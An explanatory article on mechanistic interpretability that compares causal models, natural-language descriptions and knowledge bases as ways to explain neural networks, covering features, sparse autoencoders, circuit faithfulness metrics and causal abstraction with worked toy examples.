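# What counts as a good explanation of a neural network: causal abstraction, natural language and knowledge bases compared

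## What is inside a neural network, and in what forms can it be explained?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions many times. The input numbers may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output numbers may represent the name of an object or the next word of an answer. Programmers design the layout of the calculation, but a training procedure finds the numbers that multiply the inputs. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines the calculations inside them.

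A researcher explaining a neural network may propose a small algorithm and match its steps to parts of the network, describe the parts in English, or list the facts and rules that the network is supposed to store. These explanation languages are called causal models, natural language and knowledge bases, respectively. All three refer to the same few objects inside the network.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

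A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) locates the network's knowledge in them. The weights usually start as small random numbers, and a learning algorithm adjusts them in small steps until the outputs for a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers that each layer, or stage of the calculation, computes for a given input.

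A neuron computes a single number in such a list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. In a small, invented network that adds two-digit numbers, one neuron might receive the two ones digits, with weights of 1 and a constant of −9. For 47 + 38 it computes 7 + 8 − 9 = 6. For 42 + 31 it computes 2 + 1 − 9 = −6, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron is therefore active exactly when a pupil adding on paper would carry a one.

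Its activation is 6 here and would be 1 for ones digits that add up to 10, whereas the carry is 1 in both cases. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights and a constant of −10, so that it computes 5 for 47 + 38. The first neuron's activation minus the second's is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none, so a later layer can obtain the carry by subtraction.

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the step for layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

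h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the residual stream before the layer, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention adds its output. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and "neuron" in a transformer usually means one of the MLP's internal units. Since every part only adds to the stream, the final state is the sum of the original token's numbers and all later contributions, and a researcher can study those contributions one by one.

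### A complete description that nobody can read

Anyone who has a network's weights can see all of this arithmetic. For example, anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (its weights and constants). The file and the layout of the calculation together describe the network completely, so a person with unlimited time could work out every output by hand. But nobody understands the model by reading its parameters, and reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

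Even a short list of weights can be hard to understand. The invented addition network might have only a few hundred, which would fit on a printed page. But after real training, the page would hold values such as 0.98 and −9.03, with nothing to show that they carry digits. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company Anthropic's summary of a 2023 paper, makes the same point. Researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour they see. An explanation has to leave out some of the detail to give people something they can use, and how much it may leave out is a separate question.

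### Neurons, features and directions

Early research found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but many others did not, so the neuron is a less natural unit to explain than it looks. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known image model, one neuron was active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. A label for such a neuron either lists unrelated items or is wrong much of the time.

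For this reason many researchers have turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, though not necessarily with a single neuron. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations. To measure the feature, one multiplies each activation by the matching number of the direction and adds the results. In the toy network, the direction for the carry is (1, −1). For 47 + 38, the two neurons have activations (6, 5), so the measurement is 1 × 6 + (−1) × 5 = 1. Adding more of the direction to the activations should also strengthen the feature's effect on the output.

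The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form only some. The weak form is much better supported, because researchers have read many concepts off single directions and changed a network's behaviour by adding those directions to its activations. The days of the week and the months are clear exceptions to the strong form. They lie on circular loops in activation space, according to *The world inside neural networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire. A loop needs at least two dimensions, because no straight line can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order.

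If features are directions, there can be many more of them than neurons. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is in the thousands, it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active at once, they interfere little with one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have neurons. Neurons would then be polysemantic because each would take part in many features.

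A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such features. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction D(z). The second penalizes active features, which drives most of the strengths to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Anthropic used this type of method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as far easier to interpret. The method produces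 only directions and strengths, so a person or another language model still has to name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

Researchers have argued for years over whether this detour is necessary, and several publications from late 2026 defend the neuron as a unit of explanation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, a neuron's meanings mostly grow out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, though the figure depends on what counts as a single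 function.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" to the answer both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

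A network can take a long time to explain even if its neurons rarely mix meanings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one model, and its loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share when explaining one prediction, because each of those neurons needs a description. Barez and colleagues also treat superposition as unproven, partly because neurons can mix meanings even in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. Researchers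 use explanations of both neurons and directions.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers can record every activation in a network and learn much from the recordings alone. A common method is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If a probe on the addition network correctly predicts whether the first number is above 50, that information is present at the probed layer. But later layers may not use it, and the network might give the same answers without it.

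To find out, researchers change the activations while the network is running and look at the output. The two basic interventions are ablation and patching. Ablation removes something, for instance by setting a neuron or a direction to zero. If the direction (1, −1) supplies the carry, then ablating it should change the answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75 and leave the answer to 42 + 31 at 73. Patching replaces part of the activations with values from a run on another input. A researcher could run the network on 47 + 38, save the value along the carry direction, and insert it during a run on 42 + 31. The answer should then be 83 instead of 73, because the inserted carry adds ten.

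Unlike a recording, such a result is evidence about causes, but it may not identify all of them. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that researchers can use to make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. The intervention's success shows that the direction matters to refusal, but other structures in the model may matter too.

With enough interventions, researchers can trace a circuit, a part of the network's calculation that produces a particular behaviour. They draw it as a diagram whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows show how information flows between them. The toy network's circuit for carrying runs from the two ones digits through the two neurons to the tens digit of the answer. A much-studied circuit in real transformers consists of two attention heads (separate units within the attention part) that together continue a pattern from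 earlier in the text.

### One network in three languages

Imagine now that the toy network has learned to add any two numbers from 10 to 99, and that three people each explain it in a different language. (How real language models add is a separate matter.)

The first person writes a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others:

- Ones sum: S = first ones digit + second ones digit
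- Carry: C = 1 if S is greater than 9, otherwise 0
- Tens sum: T = first tens digit + second tens digit + C
- Answer: 10 × T + the last digit of S

For 47 + 38 this gives S = 15, C = 1, T = 8 and an answer of 85. The four lines cover every possible input as well as interventions. For example, one can set C to 0, follow the rules to get 75, and compare that with the network's answer after the matching change to its activations. This comparison requires knowing where C is in the network, so a separate alignment map has to tie each variable to a part of the activations. The model also leaves out how the network computes each step, such as the trick with two neurons, and somebody had to think of the algorithm before anyone could test it.

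The second person studies the direction (1, −1) and writes, "this direction is active when the ones digits pass 9". Anyone can understand the sentence without training, and its author did not need to understand the rest of the network first. English can also describe a part that nobody expected, or one that fits no tidy algorithm. But the description is imprecise. It omits how strong the activation is, and a hasty reader may wonder whether "the ones digits" means their sum or each digit separately. It also covers only when the direction is active and leaves out the tens digit, so readers can't tell from it what happens after an ablation. A second sentence could add that, but even a long list of sentences about parts would not explain how the parts work together.

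The third person writes a knowledge base. Its simplest form is a table with one row for each pair of numbers, or 90 × 90 = 8,100 rows. Each row can be a triple, which is a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (47 + 38, equals, 85). Looking up an answer takes no calculation. A program can check each row against the network, and if the network gets a sum wrong, the table can record that wrong answer, whereas the causal model would give the correct one. But no row records a carry, although 3,645 of the 8,100 sums involve one, so the table would be the same for a network that had memorised every answer as for one that carries. The table also has no rows for numbers outside its range, so it doesn't cover 112 + 9.

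A knowledge base may contain rules as well as facts. The rule that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter reduces the table to 4,095 rows. Rules for adding digits and carrying would shrink it much further, until the knowledge base held nearly the same content as the causal model. Even then, a rule about carrying could be true of every sum without corresponding to any step in the network. To find out whether it does, somebody would have to match the rule to the activations.

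## What makes an explanation faithful, complete and simple enough?

An explanation in any language can be unfaithful, like a rule about carrying that doesn't match what the network does. It can also cover only half of a mechanism, or be too long for anyone to learn from. Researchers have separate criteria for these failures, and an explanation that does well on one often does badly on another.

### Faithful or merely plausible

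*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

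People's ratings of an explanation therefore can't measure its faithfulness, and neither can how well people perform when they use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model less when they saw punctuation highlighted, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against grading explanations with human-written correct answers, because an explanation should cover the model's mistakes too.

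Some researchers see faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, they rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the proxies' results can vary across tasks and models. For causal models, the usual proxy is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps whose outcome the explanation predicts. For explanations in English, researchers use the simulation score, which measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, or the fraction of variance explained, which measures how well someone can rebuild the activations from the text.

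### Three criteria for one circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality and applies them to a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The circuit's task is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

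The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. When each head is counted separately at every token position, the circuit includes 1.1% of the total. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". The later heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output.

The researchers scored circuits by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. F(C) is the average of this difference when only the circuit C is working normally. For all other heads, they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This mean ablation preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. If M is the full model, and "\ K" means that the heads in K are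 off as well, the criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The full model's logit difference was 3.56. The circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the performance.

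Completeness matters because networks contain redundant parts. Suppose the toy addition network had two pairs of neurons for the carry, and either pair was enough. A circuit with only one pair would be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because ablating that pair would break the circuit without changing the network's answers. GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else began to copy the name.

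They added the backup heads to the circuit, which did well on completeness when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference, so part of the mechanism is missing. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head made a difference of at least 1% for some K. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would have ranked higher, but even random sets showed that it was incomplete.

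*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup heads by measuring a head's effect while also ablating others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 at picking out the backups in GPT-2 small, while ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

Many newer papers use a normalised score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

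Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average performance and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. In the same paper, completeness means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole model. This is the older criterion for the single case K = C, so a circuit can pass the new test and fail the old one.

### The score depends on the ablation

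The 87% figure depends on how the circuit was tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from another sentence (resampling) instead of averages, and rose when they ablated individual connections between heads instead of whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average can hide many prompts where the circuit matches the model poorly.

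Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of the transformer's connections carries only token positions. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another input. This leaves the position information intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, and the program fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

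Newer results also suggest that a circuit's score depends on how it is tested. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave the IOI circuit a normalised score of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with learned constants and 0.644 with resampling. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, although the researchers had found them with a form of resampling. A similar circuit in another model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a common shortcut, keeping all outgoing connections of the chosen components instead of only those in the circuit, raises accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

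A circuit can also score highly while leaving some of the model's behavior unexplained. With mean ablation, the IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit therefore explains the model's correct answers much better than its errors. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the missing combinations of head and position, agreement on errors in a separate test rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Most of the missing information was therefore in a fairly small part of the model.

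A circuit can also fail to match the model by outperforming it. The final circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has 189 heads, and in one test it favoured the right answer by a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. The formula |F(M) − F(C)| gives an error of 0.34, but someone who only checks whether the circuit can do the task would count it as a success.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further criteria. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.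 A part may therefore be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but less consistent. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

### Faithfulness has a price in length

The whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of itself, since the first two formulas give zero when C = M, but we learn nothing from it. An explanation therefore has to compress what it explains. We can measure this by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down.

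The four rules of the causal model for the toy addition network have 188 characters, or about 1,500 bits at 8 bits per character. The table of sums has 8,100 answers at 8 bits each, or 64,800 bits. Suppose the network gets 100 sums wrong. The causal model, at its original length, predicts 98.8% of the network's answers. Listing the exceptions makes it match every answer, but each exception takes 21 bits (13 to identify the sum and 8 for the answer), so the total rises to about 3,600 bits. With 3,000 wrong answers, the rules and exceptions together would be about as long as the table.

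Real circuits have a similar trade-off between faithfulness and size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), faithfulness on the IOI task levelled off after 85–90% in a model with standard training, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. In a model trained on inputs designed to cause mistakes, faithfulness kept rising steeply over the same range. A circuit's reported size therefore means little without the level of faithfulness required.

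Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to sparse autoencoders. If an SAE has D features, of which L₀ are active at once, and each strength takes B bits, describing one token's activations takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, the total is 1,405 bits per token. Listing the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

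At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits, and adding the other 7 bits gives a total of about 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7 instead of 1,999 plus 7.) The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest description of the three, though the comparison favors it somewhat, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance and the raw activations lose nothing. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to write down the dictionary once.

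The best balance can also produce more useful features. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared versions with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had features that resembled whole digits from the training data, while the features of the densest resembled small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes, which could be part of several digits.

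A short explanation can still be hard to read. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active.

### Which evidence supports which claim

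A short explanation may fit all the recordings and still misidentify the cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence with a ladder of three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

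| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Activations in a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces the refusal |
| Interventional | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompts |
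| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in that case | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

To reach the top rung, researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one change, but they have to decide what else should stay the same. When Wang and colleagues changed only what the name movers send directly to the output, the preference for the right name dropped sharply. When they ablated these heads and let the rest of the network respond, the backup heads made up for most of the loss. So the name movers were necessary for the answer "Mary" if the backups stay as they were, but mostly unnecessary if the backups can react. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed.

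Interventions also rarely show that a mechanism is unique. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also worked on the other group. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words returned different circuits that did the same job. A successful ablation therefore supports the claim that researchers have found a circuit for the behaviour, but they need further evidence to claim that it is the only one.

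In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method supported. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear wording than of false results.

### The virtues of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, not the software around it (model-level). It must refer to things that exist in the network (ontic). It must trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps (causal-mechanistic), and it must make predictions that could turn out false (falsifiable).

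They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its predicted intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The table of sums can only be behaviourally faithful, because it contains no intermediate values. The causal model could also be explanatorily faithful, once an alignment map identifies where the network represents the carry. The 87% for the IOI circuit measures behavioural faithfulness, and the evidence for the circuit's inner steps comes from separate experiments on individual heads.

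Several explanations may meet all four conditions. In one case, two research teams studied how networks perform the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. To help choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. In the following selection, E is the explanation, x the data available when somebody proposed it, and xᵢ a single observation:

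| Virtue | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the available data | P(x given E) |
| Precision | It makes narrow, risky predictions | expected value of log P(x given E) |
| Co-explanation | It connects observations with one another | log [P(x given E) / product of all P(xᵢ given E)] |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that came later | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | It is short or assumes few things | for example, description length |
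| Hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | local maximum of log P(x given E) − k(E), where k is complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | none |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose someone explains the toy network by saying that a single switch controls whether it carries, and that the switch is equally likely to be on or off. Each correct answer to a sum with a carry then has a probability of 1/2. Ten such answers together also have a probability of 1/2, because the same switch controls them all. That is 512 times the 1/1,024 probability they would have if they were independent, so the explanation has log₂ 512 = 9 bits of co-explanation.

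The addition example also shows why an explanation should be hard to vary. Changing "greater than 9" to "greater than 8" in the causal model makes 810 of the 8,100 answers wrong. Changing a row of the table affects only one answer, so the table's author could edit a row to fit any unexpected result. Fitting the data is little evidence for an explanation that could be made to fit any data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws and the ability to connect observations. Of the four methods they examined, they single out compact proofs as promising. These proofs use an explanation to guarantee something about a network's performance, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof.

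The formulas do not determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Description length is also not a neutral way to compare languages, because it depends on what the reader already knows. For example, "carry the one" is enough instruction for someone who has learned to add on paper, but someone who does not know what a digit is would need a longer explanation.

### Good for whom, and for what?

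Explanatory pluralism starts from this dependence on the reader and holds that the best explanation varies with who is asking and why. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several reasons people explain things to one another, including to learn, check someone's understanding, assign blame and persuade. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

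Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the ideal explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about its safety may require a very precise one. Joshi and colleagues argue that the evidence needed also depends on the goal. To edit a single piece of knowledge, researchers must identify individual elements of the representation, but to steer a model, they may only need to find the general region that represents a concept.

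Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose more radically that interpretability be judged by its results on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by internal measures such as sparsity. This guards against methods that improve a score without being useful. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail later. They point to probes built on SAE features, which stopped working well when the data changed.

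The objection is convincing when people want to rely on an explanation in new situations, but it does not refute pluralism. A person's purpose can determine which question to ask and how precise the answer must be, but not whether a particular direction in the activations supplies the carry. Someone who needs to know what the toy network will answer to 47 + 38 can use the table. An engineer who finds that some of its answers are ten too low needs to know where the carry is, which the table doesn't show even if it lists every wrong answer correctly.

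## How does causal abstraction state an explanation and test it?

To find where the toy network stores the carry, the engineer can look for a part of it that behaves like the variable C in the four-rule causal model. The patching experiment was a small test of this, because setting C to 1 for 42 + 31 in the causal model gives 83, the same answer the network should give after the patch. More generally, a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model and matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

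### Two routes to the same state

In a causal model, an intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. A neural network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables. Causal abstraction can therefore compare the network, as a low-level causal model L, with a readable algorithm, as a high-level causal model H.

The comparison needs a translation, τ, which takes a state of the network and returns a state of the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the main requirement as two routes that must end at the same place. On the first route, one intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting state. On the second, one translates the input and the intervention, and then runs the high-level model. For an input x and an intervention i, the requirement is

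τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

Here L_i(x) is the state of the network after the intervention i, and H_τ(i) is the high-level model after the translated intervention τ(i). The equation has to hold for every input and for every intervention that has a translation.

Some interventions on the low-level model have no counterpart in the high-level model. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the vote totals of three groups of 33 people and the winning side. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. But forcing one person to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because it leaves the other 32 votes in the group open and so doesn't set the group's total. Similarly, if a group of neurons stands for one variable, a fair test sets the whole group rather than a single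 neuron.

An earlier definition was so loose that two unrelated models could each count as an abstraction of the other if few interventions were allowed. Beckers and Halpern tightened it by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. Interpretability researchers mostly use the strictest version of Beckers and Halpern's definition, constructive abstraction, which sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group that the high-level model leaves out. The next strictest version, strong abstraction, does not require such groups, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive.

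### A worked example with four shapes

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, each a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The right answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is False. One obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

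- Left pair: Y₁ = True if x₁ = x₂, otherwise False
- Right pair: Y₂ = True if x₃ = x₄, otherwise False
- Answer: Z = True if Y₁ = Y₂, otherwise False

Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand that carries out this algorithm. The following version is slightly adapted. Each shape enters the network as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Four neurons in the first layer handle the left pair. Two of them subtract the second shape's numbers from the first's, the other two subtract the other way round, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. All four neurons are therefore zero exactly when the shapes match. Another four neurons do the same for the right pair. If p is the sum of the left four activations and q the sum of the right four, the later layers compute

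|p − q| − 0.9 × (p + q)

and the network answers False if the result is positive and True otherwise. The result is positive only when one of the pairs matches and the other doesn't.

The alignment map assigns the left four neurons to Y₁ and the right four to Y₂. It maps four zeros to True and any other activations that occur to False, and it ignores the neurons in between. According to the 2025 paper, every alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into one, and merging many values into a few.

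An interchange intervention needs a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Each has one matching pair, so the right answer to both is False.

In the high-level model, Y₁ is False for the source. Setting Y₁ to False while processing the base, where Y₂ is also False, gives two equal values, so the model predicts True.

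The left four neurons are (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0) for the source and (0, 0, 0, 0) for the base. Replacing the base values with the source values makes p 1.581 and leaves q at 1.617. The later layers then compute 0.036 − 2.878 = −2.842, so the network outputs True, as predicted. This match is good evidence because the network outputs False for both inputs without the intervention. It can output True here only by combining the left pair of one input with the right pair of the other.

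The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 for swapping both variables at once from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues checked their network on all of them and found no mismatch, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction of that network.

Trained networks rarely match so well, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the predicted answer. Suppose somebody assigns only two of the left neurons to Y₁, namely those that subtract the second shape from the first. The table compares this alignment with the correct one on five swaps of Y₁, writing P, S and T for the three shapes:

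| Base | Source | Prediction | Answer after swapping four neurons | Answer after swapping two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP TS | SP TT | True | True | True |
| PP TT | PT SS | False | False | True |
| SP TT | PP TS | True | True | False |
| TP SS | SS PT | True | True | True |
| PP SS | TP ST | False | False | False |

The IIA is 5/5 = 100% for the correct alignment and 3/5 = 60% for the other. Over all 6,561 swaps, the alignment with two neurons would score 77%, so five swaps are too few for a reliable estimate. Even 77% is a modest score, because guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time.

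The network answers all 81 inputs correctly, whatever anyone assigns to Y₁. Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. For this reason, the Stanford AI Lab recommends IIA as a stricter test than accuracy alone in a blog post about the method. But IIA is weaker than the equation with two routes. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output and ignores the model's other variables and their connections.

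### The first trained networks

When a network is trained rather than built by hand, researchers don't know where each variable is. They usually propose an algorithm first and then search the network for its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried it on a difficult language task, MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference). The network has to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

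BERT, a language model, scored 88.50% on the test set after training on the task. A BiLSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.32%, although it had learned the training examples almost perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suspected that BERT did better because it worked through the sentences phrase by phrase, as the algorithm behind the dataset does. That algorithm compares the matching words of the two sentences, uses the results to compare the phrases that contain them, and continues up to the whole sentences.

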